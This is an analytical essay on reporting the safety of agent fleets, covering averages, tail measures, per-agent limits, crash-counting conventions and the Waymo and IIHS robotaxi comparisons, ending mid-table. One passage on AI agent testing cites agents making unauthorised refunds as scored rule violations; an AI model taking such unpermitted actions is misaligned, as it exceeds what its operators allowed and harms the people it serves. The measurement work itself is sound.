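# Reporting the safety of many agents: average, worst case, distribution or a limit for each agent

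## What does one safety figure for many agents count?

A fleet safety figure is a single number that summarises the safety records of many machines or programs. A robotaxi company may publish its crashes per million miles, and a warehouse operator may publish its collisions per thousand robot-hours. The developer of an AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks on its own using tools such as a browser or a database) may publish the share of test runs in which the agent broke a rule. Regulators, insurers and customers use such numbers to compare fleets. Whoever calculates the number has to choose what counts as one event and how to combine the counts from separate machines. Either choice can change which fleet appears safer.

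An *agent* is one unit whose safety somebody records: a vehicle, a robot, a learned controller or one running copy of an AI model. A *fleet* is a set of agents that one operator runs or one report covers, often with the same software. Driverless cars fit this definition well because companies, rather than private owners, run and maintain them. Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2024) note this in *RAVE Checklist*, which gives fifteen recommendations for crash studies from a working group of academics, insurers and robotaxi companies. *Exposure* is the amount of activity in which harm could occur, such as miles, hours or runs. The *incident rate* is the number of harmful events divided by exposure.

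The division matters because raw counts tend to grow with the fleet. In a small example, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) pairs driverless-car incidents from a public database of AI failures with the miles that companies logged in California. The monthly count drifted up while the rate per million miles drifted down. Neither change is statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.775 and p = 0.274), and the count covers more years than the rate, so neither is evidence of a safety trend. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that geography, operating conditions and the construction of the *benchmark* (the comparison rate, such as that of human drivers in the same area) can still make a comparison between rates misleading.

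### Three fleets of a hundred robots

In a fleet of n agents, agent i has xᵢ incidents in hᵢ hours, so its incident rate is rᵢ = xᵢ / hᵢ. There are two ways to average these rates. The *pooled average* divides total incidents by total hours, Σxᵢ / Σhᵢ, so agents with more hours count for more. The *unweighted mean*, Σrᵢ / n, counts every agent equally.

Aviation has an official pooled average. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration for airplane manufacturers, defines the "average probability per flight hour" of a failure. It is the predicted number of occurrences over the operating life of all airplanes of a type, divided by the total hours those airplanes will fly. (The same document uses "exposure time" for something else, the interval between two moments at which a part is known to work.)

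Suppose three warehouse fleets have 100 robots each. In Fleet A, every robot has a true rate of 1.0 incidents per 1,000 hours. Fleet B has 99 robots with a rate of 0.5 and one with a rate of 30. Fleet C has 90 robots with a rate of 0.2 and ten with a rate of 6. All robots work the same number of hours, so each fleet's pooled average equals its unweighted mean.

| Figure | How to compute it | Fleet A | Fleet B | Fleet C |
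|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Σrᵢ / n | 1.0 | 0.795 | 0.78 |
| 95th percentile | rate of the 95th robot, counting up from the safest | 1.0 | 0.5 | 6.0 |
| Average of the worst 5% | sum of the five highest rates / 5 | 1.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Maximum | highest rᵢ | 1.0 | 30 | 6.0 |
| Robots above a limit of 2 | count of robots with rᵢ > 2 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one incident in a ten-hour shift | 1 − e^(−Σrᵢt), with t = 0.01 thousand hours | 63% | 55% | 54% |

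Fleet C has the lowest mean, Fleet B the lowest 95th percentile and Fleet A the lowest maximum, so each of the three operators could advertise its fleet as the safest without lying.

The means of Fleets B and C are so close that differences in working hours could easily change which one ranks as safer. If the operator of Fleet C gives its ten bad robots twice the hours of the others, the unweighted mean stays at 0.78, but the pooled average rises to 1.25 and C becomes the worst of the three. If the bad robot in Fleet B works only a tenth of the usual hours, B's pooled average falls to 0.53. Of the two figures, the pooled average is the right one for the number of people hurt last year, and the unweighted mean is the right one for the quality of a robot picked at random from the fleet.

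A *quantile* is the smallest rate such that at least a stated share of the agents have that rate or a lower one. The 95th percentile of Fleet B is 0.5 because the robot with a rate of 30 is number 100 in the ranking. Switching from the 95th to the 90th percentile lowers Fleet C's figure from 6.0 to 0.2 and moves the fleet from last place to first. So the choice of percentile needs a reason, ideally one that the operator gave before seeing the data.

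The *tail average* is the mean of a stated share of the values, taken from the worst end. Its technical name is conditional value at risk (CVaR), and some authors call it expected shortfall. Both the measure and the term "value at risk", which means the quantile, came to robotics and machine learning from finance. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (2017) compares expected cost, worst case, quantile and tail average as ways for a robot to weigh its own uncertain costs. *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (2025) applies the quantile and tail average to the losses of AI agents that work in combination.

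Two definitions of the tail average can give different results when many agents have the same rate, as they do here. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the expected value of all outcomes at or below a low quantile. (The paper scores performance, where low is bad; for incident rates, the tail is the upper one.) With smoothly spread data, this formula agrees with the mean of the worst 5%, but in Fleet B it doesn't. The 95th percentile is 0.5 and every robot in the fleet has a rate of at least 0.5, so the mean of all robots at or above the quantile is the fleet mean, 0.795. Fleet B therefore has the best tail of the three fleets by that formula, but the worst by the average of the five worst robots, the definition used in the table. A report that gives a tail average for a small fleet should therefore state how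 it handled ties.

Limits turn a figure into a pass or a fail. A *per-agent limit* is a bound that every agent must meet separately, so rᵢ ≤ L for all i. A *team limit* is a bound on the sum or mean over all agents. With a per-agent limit of 2, only Fleet A passes. With a team limit of 0.8 on the mean, B and C pass and A fails. The result also depends on the level of the limit. With a per-agent limit of 0.8, all three fleets fail, A because all its robots exceed the limit and B because of one robot, which an operator could switch off.

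The *fleet failure probability* is the chance that at least one agent fails in a stated period. If agent i fails with probability pᵢ, and the agents fail independently, it equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). For robots with constant rates, this reduces to the expression in the table, which depends only on the sum of the rates, so it ranks fleets of equal size and hours exactly as the mean does. Unlike the mean, it also depends on fleet size. If Fleet A grew to a thousand robots of the same kind, its mean would still be 1.0, but the chance of at least one incident in a ten-hour shift would rise from 63% to more than 99.9%.

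Independence is a doubtful assumption for agents that run the same software. Suppose each shift has a 1% chance of a single fault that causes an incident at all 100 robots. The expected number of incidents per shift is one, as in Fleet A. The fleet failure probability is 1% instead of 63%, which can look like a great improvement even though every failure now involves all 100 robots. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) treats assuming independence as the central mistake in governing a fleet of AI agents. It warns against setting the total acceptable risk on that assumption, and rates two agents on different base models as a materially safer pair than two otherwise identical agents on the same one.

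Some operators prefer to publish the inverse of a rate, such as miles between crashes. For one agent, the rate and its inverse carry the same information, but differences between inverses are hard to read. In an example from Scanlon and colleagues' checklist, one driving system goes 1 million miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and another goes 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. The gap is 250,000 miles both times, yet the first system cuts crashes per mile by 25% and the second by 50%. Averaging the inverse across agents makes comparisons even more misleading. Fleet C has 22% fewer incidents than Fleet A, but its mean time between incidents, taken robot by robot, is more than four times as long, at about 4,500 hours against 1,000.

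### Crashes, crashed vehicles and injured people

So far, we have treated an incident as a single event that happens to one robot. On the road, one event can involve several vehicles and people, so someone has to decide which of them to count before calculating an average.

Waymo, the American robotaxi company, explains the problem on its safety data page with two cars that each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other. That is one crash and two crashed vehicles in 200 miles of driving. The *crash-level rate* is 0.5 crashes per 100 miles, and the *vehicle-level rate* is 1 crashed vehicle per 100 miles. If we extend the example so that the collision hurts three people, the *person-level rate* is 1.5 injured people per 100 miles.

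A robotaxi also drives 100 miles and then collides with a car from outside its fleet. The operator knows only its own miles and crashes, so it records one crash in 100 miles. The robotaxi looks twice as dangerous as a human driver when this is compared with the human crash-level rate of 0.5 per 100 miles. But each of the two human drivers also crashed once in 100 miles.

The mismatch is large in real data. In *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023) count 5.9 million police-reported crashes and 10.5 million crashed vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles in the United States in 2022. That makes about 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so the second rate is 78% higher. A robotaxi fleet with 2.5 police-reported crashes per million miles would be about a third worse than human drivers by the first benchmark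 and about a quarter better by the second.

The same paper names five earlier publications that compared human crash-level rates with vehicle-level rates for automated cars. A table of past benchmarks in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, by Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), marks six studies as not using vehicle-level rates. Waymo employees wrote both papers, and the correction makes Waymo look better, but the arithmetic is right and anyone can redo it from public totals. The confusion persists in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, which calls its 1.67 database incidents per million driverless miles comparable to about 2.1 police-reported human crashes per million miles. The two figures count events reported in different ways, and the human benchmark is a crash-level rate.

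The number of injured people per mile seems closest to what matters. Waymo grants that it has merit as a measure of the total burden of crashes, but objects to using it to compare fleets. Suppose every robotaxi crashes once per 100 miles, always with one other car, and each crash injures two people. While the fleet is small, the other car is almost always from outside it, so there are two injured people per 100 fleet miles. Once robotaxis are so common that they collide mostly with each other, the same two injuries are spread over 200 fleet miles, and the rate halves even though no car has become safer. Dividing the number of injured people by the number of vehicles in the crash removes this effect, but then an injury in a single-car crash counts more than the same injury in a pile-up.

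A more practical obstacle is that federal crash reports on automated vehicles give only the worst injury in each crash, not the number of people hurt at each level of severity, so nobody can compute a person-level rate from them. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns* (2025), which works from 2,703 such records, describes the field "Highest Injury Severity Alleged" as the highest confirmed or alleged injury level that the reporting company gives.

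Waymo scores each crash by the most severe injury to anyone in the whole crash sequence. It counts everyone because a score for its own passengers alone would leave out the pedestrians, cyclists and occupants of other cars whom a robotaxi might hurt. This seems a sound reason for counting everyone but a weaker one for using the maximum, which the company justifies mainly by common practice in crash research and the layout of police reports. The drawback of the maximum is that a crash with one serious injury gets the same score as a crash with five.

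Waymo's top severity category, "serious injury or worse", combines deaths and serious injuries. Counting serious injuries alone would be misleading, because a vehicle whose crashes killed people outright would score very well. The headline finding is that Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers over the same distance, through June 2026. This is a vehicle-level figure, pooled across the fleet, that classifies each crash by its worst injury.

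Tests of AI agents have the same structure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to list the rules that an agent broke in each task. Each violation gets a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0 for low, medium or high severity. A task's score is the weight of its worst violation, and the harm score is calculated from the average of these scores over all tasks with a violation. An agent that makes four unauthorised refunds in one conversation can therefore get the same harm score as an agent that makes one. The group leaves safety out of its overall reliability score, arguing that rare catastrophes would disappear in an average with other qualities.

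### The worst 5% of what?

A quantile or a tail average needs a population, and three different populations go by similar names.

One is the set of agents, as in the three fleets above, where the figures describe how much the robots differ from each other. The public can rarely see this for robotaxis. Waymo's download files give miles by city and by map cell but not by car, so an outsider can't compare vehicles.

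A safety figure can also summarize repeated runs of a single agent, where the agent stays the same and only chance varies. Chan and colleagues distinguish training runs from runs of a finished controller in reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error from a score. Training the same algorithm several times from different random starting points produces different controllers, and a tail average across those training runs measures how badly the unlucky ones perform. A tail average across many runs of one finished controller measures how badly it performs in its worst runs. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) makes the same distinction for programs that defend computer networks, using a measure of spread across training runs and a tail average across repeated runs of each trained program. A fleet in which each robot learned for itself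 has both kinds of variation, while a fleet of exact copies has only the second, plus any differences due to hardware and location.

The two are easy to confuse because identical agents can have different incident counts by chance. If every robot in Fleet A works 1,000 hours and incidents happen independently, about 37 of the 100 robots will have no incidents and about eight will have three or more, even though all 100 are equally safe.

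An average over runs can also hide how an agent fails. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times because a success rate cannot distinguish an agent that always fails at particular tasks from one that fails at random. For example, two agents could both have a 90% success rate on ten tasks, where the first always solves nine of them and never the tenth, and the second solves each task nine times out of ten. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) measures the probability that k runs of a task all succeed, averaged across tasks. For k = 5, this is 90% for the first agent and 59% for the second. An operator can avoid giving the first agent the task it fails, but the second may fail on any task.

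The last population is the people exposed to the robots, and a distribution over robots does not show how injuries are spread among them. Suppose every robot works 1,000 hours a year in a warehouse with 200 workers, and each incident hurts one person. Fleet A, where all robots are alike, causes 100 injuries a year. If 50 of its robots share a narrow packing hall with ten workers, those ten suffer five injuries a year each, and the other 190 workers suffer about one every four years each. Fleet C causes 78 injuries a year. If its robots rotate through the whole building, each worker can expect 0.39 injuries a year. Fleet A therefore has by far the worst-exposed workers, even though its highest incident rate for any one robot is the lowest of the fleets.

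Engineers in the chemical industry distinguish *individual risk* from *societal risk*. Individual risk is the total risk to one specified person from every hazard they face, and societal risk is the risk to everyone exposed, taking into account how many people an event would affect. An operator that logs incidents only by which robot was involved can calculate neither. For individual risk, it also needs to know who was working near which machines, and for how long.

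## What does a fleet-wide average show, and what does it hide?

Robotaxi safety reports usually give a pooled average next to the same figure for human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund, published such a comparison in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) puts the crash rate for Waymo's driverless cars at 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo's rate is 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Both rates count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, so the comparison doesn't mix the two.

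This is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than the average human driver. The size of the gap is less certain than the interval implies, because it also depends on which incidents the researchers counted as crashes and where they measured human driving.

### From 1,692 reports to 64 crashes

Since 2021 the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. Until June 2025 this included even the slightest contact. Human drivers leave many crashes unreported. Waymo cites an NHTSA estimate that 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of crashes with injuries are not reported to police. Directly comparing reported crashes would therefore include robotaxi scratches that human drivers would probably not have reported.

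Teoh and colleagues merged duplicates among 1,692 reports on automated cars from July 2021 to December 2024, which left 977 incidents. They dropped 239 that happened off public roads, happened while a human was driving or weren't crashes (a parking gate arm hitting the car, for example), and two more with unusable descriptions. For the other 736, the three authors read the company's description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous name on it. They accepted an answer if at least two of them agreed, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They answered "yes" for 80 incidents and "maybe" for 79, and counted both. Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved Waymo's driverless cars, which had driven about 50 million miles in total.

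The human rate is about 900,000 crashed vehicles in 222 billion miles, based on police databases in Arizona, California and Texas. It excludes interstates and freeways, where driverless Waymo cars did not yet run. Other companies, including Cruise, published little or no mileage, so the study has no crash rate for them.

The result depends heavily on the "yes" and "maybe" judgements, which were based on short texts that Waymo itself wrote. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 incidents in the sample. Counting all of them would have given a rate of 7.4 per million miles, 83% above the human rate. Counting only the 25 clear cases would have given a rate of 0.5, 88% below the human rate. Neither would be a fair comparison.

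As a check, the authors looked at how often the federal reports noted police involvement. The share was 16% for the "no" cases, 42% for "maybe" and 68% for "yes". They took this as a sign that they had, if anything, counted too many crashes. The totals point the other way. Sixteen percent of the 577 "no" cases is about 92 crashes, and together with the other two groups that makes roughly 180 crashes with police involvement, more than the 159 that the authors counted. If the same shares hold for Waymo's driverless cars, about 83 of their crashes involved the police, and the gap to human drivers narrows from 68% to 59%. (Police may turn out more readily for a robotaxi than for an ordinary car, in which case 59% is too low.)

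In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to recode the federal reports with a similar rule. Among incidents selected the way IIHS selected them, the model marked 26.8% as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% for the human readers. Scaling up Waymo's 64 crashes in that proportion gives a gap of 61%. Jang also found that the descriptions leave out details. Of the 512 reports that list a police agency in a separate field, the model labelled 240 as not reportable, nearly always because the description never mentioned the police. I therefore read the IIHS data as showing a gap of roughly 60% to 70%.

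### Four cities in one average

The 68% combines four cities with very different results.

| City, 2021–2024 | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
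| All | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

We can learn almost nothing from the Austin figure because it is based on two crashes. Much of San Francisco's apparent weakness comes from the human crash data used for comparison. The human crash rate there is about half that of Phoenix, and 53% of the crashes in police records involved an injury or death, compared with 29% in Phoenix. San Francisco's records probably leave out more of the minor crashes. Arizona's threshold for a police report was $300 of damage, compared with $1,000 in California. Waymo (2025) also cites systematic underreporting of minor crashes in California, in release notes explaining why its website no longer shows comparisons of police-reported crashes.

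Injury crashes are harder to leave out of the records, and the cities look much more alike on this measure. Waymo's injury-crash rate was 81% lower in Phoenix, 78% lower in Los Angeles and about 75% lower in San Francisco.

The pooled human rate has another flaw, which is that people and robotaxis divide their driving differently between the cities. Human drivers did 41% of their miles in the Los Angeles area and 12% in the San Francisco area, whereas Waymo did 10% and 32%. The remedy is to *reweight* the benchmark. If bₖ is the human rate in city k and wₖ is the share of Waymo's miles in that city, the reweighted benchmark is

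B = Σ wₖbₖ

With the IIHS figures, the human crash rate weighted by Waymo's mix of cities is 0.565 × 4.63 + 0.321 × 2.40 + 0.103 × 4.01 + 0.011 × 3.48, or about 3.84 crashes per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about 192 crashes in 50 million miles, three times Waymo's 64. Waymo's crash rate is then 67% lower than the human rate, instead of 68%.

The change is so small partly by luck. Compared with human drivers, Waymo drove a larger share of its miles in both the city with the lowest human crash rate and the city with the highest, and the two effects nearly cancel. A fleet that drove 90% of its miles in San Francisco and 10% in Phoenix would have a reweighted benchmark of 2.62. If its cars were exactly as safe as local human drivers in both cities, they would still look 35% safer against the pooled figure of 4.06. Reweighting matters most when human rates differ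 widely between places and the fleet concentrates at one end of the range.

Finer weights don't always improve a benchmark. Weighting by city and year raises the benchmark to 4.12 and the gap to 69%, mainly because the human crash rate in Phoenix rose from 4.56 to 5.55 in 2024, when Waymo did most of its driving there. That rate rose because the official estimate of miles driven fell by 18% while the number of human crashes hardly changed. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in state reporting.

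### San Francisco's human drivers: 1.27 or 6.71 injury crashes?

Waymo's own data run to June 2026 and cover 271.3 million driverless miles, more than five times as many as the IIHS study. The company publishes these rates for crashes in which anyone reported an injury:

| City, through June 2026 | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate per million miles | Human benchmark per million miles | Difference |
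|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

San Francisco now has the largest reduction because Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is unusually high there, at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's own rate in the city, 0.67, equals its fleet average. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate there at 1.27, less than a fifth of Waymo's benchmark.

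Part of this gap comes from a correction for underreporting. Waymo assumes that police miss 32% of injury crashes, so it divides the police figure by 0.68. Without this correction, 6.71 would be about 4.56. IIHS made no such correction because it had already tried to remove the robotaxi crashes that a human driver would not have reported.

That leaves a factor of about 3.6, which must come mostly from the choice of area and roads. IIHS used the whole San Francisco urbanized area, including Oakland, although Waymo drove roughly within San Francisco itself. Waymo starts from the county and then reweights by map cell, using the formula above with cells of about half a square mile in place of cities. People hail robotaxis mostly in dense districts, where human drivers crash more often. According to Waymo's release notes, this reweighting raised the injury benchmark for all its cities together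 from 2.97 to 3.84, or 29%, in the data through July 2024. If the effect in San Francisco was about the same, a factor of 2.8 remains for the difference between the city and the wider region.

The areas also differ in their mix of roads. Both benchmarks exclude freeways, but a wide urban region still has many fast main roads, where people drive long distances between junctions. In the IIHS data for all cities, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. California's crash records also often lacked location data, so the researchers matched crashes to the area by place name and may have missed some. These effects can't be separated using the published figures.

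The narrower area is the better choice for estimating what would have happened if human drivers had made Waymo's trips. I'd still treat 6.71 with caution, because the 32% is a national estimate and Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may vary between places. The map-cell method also doesn't account for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

The choice of benchmark for San Francisco also affects the fleet-wide figure, because the city has 30% of Waymo's miles but accounts for 54% of the injury crashes that the benchmark predicts for the whole fleet. If we replace the city's benchmark rate of 6.71 with 1.87, the IIHS rate after Waymo's correction for underreporting, the fleet-wide reduction shrinks from 82% to 71%. Both figures clearly support the conclusion that Waymo has fewer injury crashes.

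### Intersections, cyclists and empty cars

The reduction also varies by type of crash. At the human benchmark rate, Waymo would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but it had 15. It would have had 169 front-to-rear injury crashes, but it had 88. Front-to-rear crashes make up about a sixth of injury crashes in the benchmark but nearly half of Waymo's.

The IIHS study separates the two roles in a rear-end crash. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers ran into Waymo's cars 40% less often than into human-driven ones, with an interval from 65% less to 3% more. That pattern makes sense, since a driver has much more control over hitting the car in front than over being hit from behind. Jang found a similar imbalance using only the mix of crash types. This method needs no mileage data, so it can include other companies,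 but it can't show whether any of them crashes more or less often.

In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate. Waymo had three such crashes, and the human rate predicts 2.5. The interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69, so the data are consistent with anything from a 62% reduction to a rate nearly four times as high. Waymo's later figures are much more informative, with nine injury crashes involving cyclists against a benchmark of 65. They count only injury crashes and use Waymo's higher benchmarks, so the comparison isn't exactly the same, but a raised risk to cyclists now looks unlikely.

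Such a risk could have been large without showing up in the total. Suppose Waymo's cars had been in three times as many injury crashes with cyclists as the benchmark predicts, 195 instead of the actual nine. The fleet's total would have risen from 183 injury crashes to 369, which is still 64% below the benchmark of 1,023, so the company could truthfully have advertised a large improvement in safety.

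Severe crashes raise the opposite problem, because the difference is large but rests on few events. Waymo had three crashes with serious injury or worse where the benchmark predicts 58, a 95% reduction. A difference this large is very unlikely to be chance. But Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as "unknown" until it obtains the report, so the count could still rise by a few. For deaths, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) cites a national rate of 1.37 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would cause about four deaths in the distance Waymo has covered. Waymo says it has too few miles to publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes yet.

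Part of the reduction in injuries comes from cars having nobody in them. In 31 of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, the Waymo car was empty. Jang found that 28% of driverless crashes in a comparable sample caused an injury, against 66% of human ones. The share was 44% when the driverless car was occupied, so empty cars account for about 42% of the difference. Trips with passengers may also differ from empty trips in route, time and speed. Waymo answers that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment are also down, by 82%. I find that convincing evidence of fewer violent crashes. An empty seat is a real benefit for public health because there is one person fewer to hurt, but it doesn't make a robotaxi any safer for someone riding in it.

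The IIHS figure of 81% fewer injuries per mile than human drivers may also be too high, because it counts 14 Waymo crashes and leaves out seven in which the injury level was unknown. If all seven caused injuries, the reduction would be about 72%, before any similar adjustment to the human rate.

### More crashes in Los Angeles, at a lower rate

Waymo's crash count in Los Angeles County has grown with its fleet. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports figures from a public crash dashboard that the *Los Angeles Times* reviewed: 69 crashes in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 in 2026 up to October 5. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 244.

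Mileage grew faster than the number of crashes. Waymo's driverless cars covered 5.0 million miles in Los Angeles in 2024 and, based on Waymo's running total for December 2025, about 32.7 million in 2025. The totals for March and June 2026 add 14.0 and 15.3 million. If the cars kept up the spring pace through September, they drove about 44.5 million miles in the first nine months of 2026. The rate therefore fell from 13.7 crashes per million miles in 2024 to 6.7 in 2025 and roughly 4.2 in 2026. Enrico gives a steeper fall, from 57 in 2023 to under six in 2026, but the 2023 rate means little because it corresponds to about eight crashes in only 0.14 million driverless miles.

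A change in the rules may explain some of the decline. Since June 2025, according to Waymo's release notes, companies no longer have to report a crash that causes no injury and less than $1,000 of damage, unless only one vehicle was involved or the robotaxi did the striking. This exempts light bumps from other cars, which are probably common, since the robotaxi was standing still in 82 of the 186 crashes in Los Angeles in 2026. If the dashboard draws on the federal reports, its later totals are too low for a fair comparison with 2024. Rates of injury crashes don't have this problem, because companies must report those crashes under both sets of rules.

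Whether robotaxis reduce the number of people hurt on a city's streets depends on both their crash rate and what their trips replace. With an injury-crash rate 82% below the human one, robotaxis could drive about 5.6 miles for each human mile they replaced before the number of injury crashes rose. Robotaxi miles that replace a bus ride, or no trip at all, add crashes. Teoh and colleagues warn that extra traffic could reduce or even reverse the benefit. Waymo replies, incorrectly, that total driving would have to grow by more than 80%, which it considers unrealistic. If robotaxis replaced only 1% of human miles, the benefit would be gone before total driving had grown by 5%.

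### Is safer than the average driver safe enough?

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor, are among the main critics of judging robotaxis by the average. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), they accept that an automated car should cause no more harm overall than human drivers do, a condition known as *positive risk balance*, but argue that meeting it is not enough.

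The human benchmark includes people who drive drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so a company that beats it hasn't shown that its cars drive as well as a careful person. Teoh and colleagues make the same point about their own result. If impaired drivers cause a share d of crashes in a share m of miles, the rate for everyone else is the average rate times (1 − d) / (1 − m). With invented figures of 20% of crashes in 2% of miles, the IIHS benchmark falls from 4.06 to 3.31 and Waymo's advantage from 68% to 61%. To erase the advantage, those 2% of miles would have to produce about 69% of all crashes, so excluding drunk drivers probably wouldn't overturn the IIHS result. Nobody can calculate the effect properly, because there are no records of how many miles people drive drunk or distracted.

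Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, agree that a crash rate below the human average doesn't by itself show that a system is free of unreasonable risk. They describe a stricter test, in which Waymo compares how its system and a model of a human driver avoid simulated collisions. The model is fitted to human near-crashes and represents a driver who is unimpaired and always has their eyes on the developing conflict. No real person can match this driver all the time, since everyone looks away from the road now and then. But the test covers only responses to hazards that other road users create, not dangerous situations that the robotaxi itself causes.

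The average car in the benchmark is also older than a robotaxi. Koopman and Widen imagine an automated fleet with 10% fewer deaths than human drivers, where the whole gain comes from automatic emergency braking. The computer driver is more dangerous than a person driving the same model, but the comparison with older cars hides this. They call it a *risk subsidy*. Insurance data suggest that this isn't happening at Waymo. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than all human-driven cars, and 86% and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models. Newer equipment therefore seems to explain very little of the difference, though the study isn't independent, because the insurer Swiss Re carried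 it out with Waymo.

The total can also fall while the danger to particular people rises. In one of Koopman and Widen's hypothetical cases, automated cars halve the number of road deaths, but everyone they harm is a child getting on or off a school bus. Most people would find that unacceptable, but the average would show only the improvement. Waymo's published data are evidence against a shift of risk onto broad groups, with injury crashes down by 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. The data don't report children, road workers or wheelchair users separately, so a shift of risk onto one of these groups could go unnoticed.

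The objection I find most persuasive is that a good average doesn't excuse a specific fault. Koopman and Widen describe a fleet that cuts pedestrian deaths by 90%, with every remaining death caused by a car rolling through a stop sign. A good record on other streets would not excuse a human driver who did this. If the company can correct the fault at reasonable cost, the deaths it causes in the meantime are avoidable, however many lives the fleet has saved. The average can still justify running the fleet, since the human drivers who replaced it would kill more people.

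Waymo says its claim to be safe enough rests on its *safety case*, not on the fleet-wide average. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a version of the system poses no unreasonable risk. The company sets criteria for the vehicle's design, driving behaviour and operations, and checks each new version against them before release. It later uses crash statistics to test whether the process worked. In principle, this approach can catch specific bad behaviour that an average hides, because a habit of rolling through stop signs should fail a criterion whatever the crash rate. The weakness is that the public can recalculate the crash rates but has to take the criteria largely on trust, although Waymo says the process gets independent analysis.

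Koopman also makes a separate argument about public opinion in *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*. He calls a positive risk balance "table stakes" and predicts that people will judge each serious crash by whether they themselves would have avoided it. His example is the Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian trapped underneath it, which no reasonable human driver would have done. He may well be right about how people react, but people can be wrong about which fleet is safer, and his prediction gives no reason to think the average misleads a regulator who wants fewer injuries.

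The strongest case for using the average comes from public health. Waymo estimates that, at 4 million miles a week, it prevents about one serious-injury crash every eight days. This fits its later data, which imply 0.2 fewer such crashes per million miles. Waymo also cites a study by the research institute RAND that compared releasing automated cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years until they are much safer. In the model, releasing them earlier prevented more harm.

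Koopman and Widen object that early deployment can impose extra risk on today's road users for the sake of future ones. This objection is strong against cars that are still more dangerous than human drivers, but much weaker against a fleet that already has fewer injury crashes per mile. They also cite a survey-based estimate by Liu and colleagues that people might tolerate automated cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, and would broadly accept them at a hundred times. Waymo's injury-crash rate is 5.6 times lower than its own benchmark, and the IIHS rate for all crashes is 3.2 times lower than the human one. The same fleet would therefore be tolerable by the first comparison but not by the second.

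## Can incident counts identify the worst agent?

For the three warehouse fleets above, we knew every robot's true incident rate. A real operator has only counts, and when incidents are rare, a robot often has the highest count just by chance. Counts can reliably identify the worst agent only if it is many times more dangerous than the others, or if every agent has worked long enough to have many incidents.

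### A thousand identical robots

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 identical robots that each average one incident a year, and incidents happen independently. The count for each robot then follows a *Poisson distribution*, the standard model for independent events at a constant rate. If the mean is μ, the probability of exactly k incidents is e^(−μ)μᵏ / k!. In a typical year, about 368 of the robots have no incidents and about 19 have four or more.

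The highest count in the fleet is at most k only if every robot has at most k incidents. For n robots, this gives

P(highest count ≤ k) = P(one robot's count ≤ k)ⁿ

The probability that a single robot has at most five incidents in a year is 0.9994, but the probability that all 1,000 do is only 0.55. The probability that all 1,000 have at most four is 0.03. The worst robot therefore has five incidents in 53% of years and six in another 37%. An operator who took this count as the robot's true rate would think it five or six times as dangerous as the rest of the fleet, when all the robots have the same true rate.

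The highest count also grows with the number of robots:

| Robots, each expecting one incident | Two most likely values of the highest count | Chance of one or the other |
|---|---|---|
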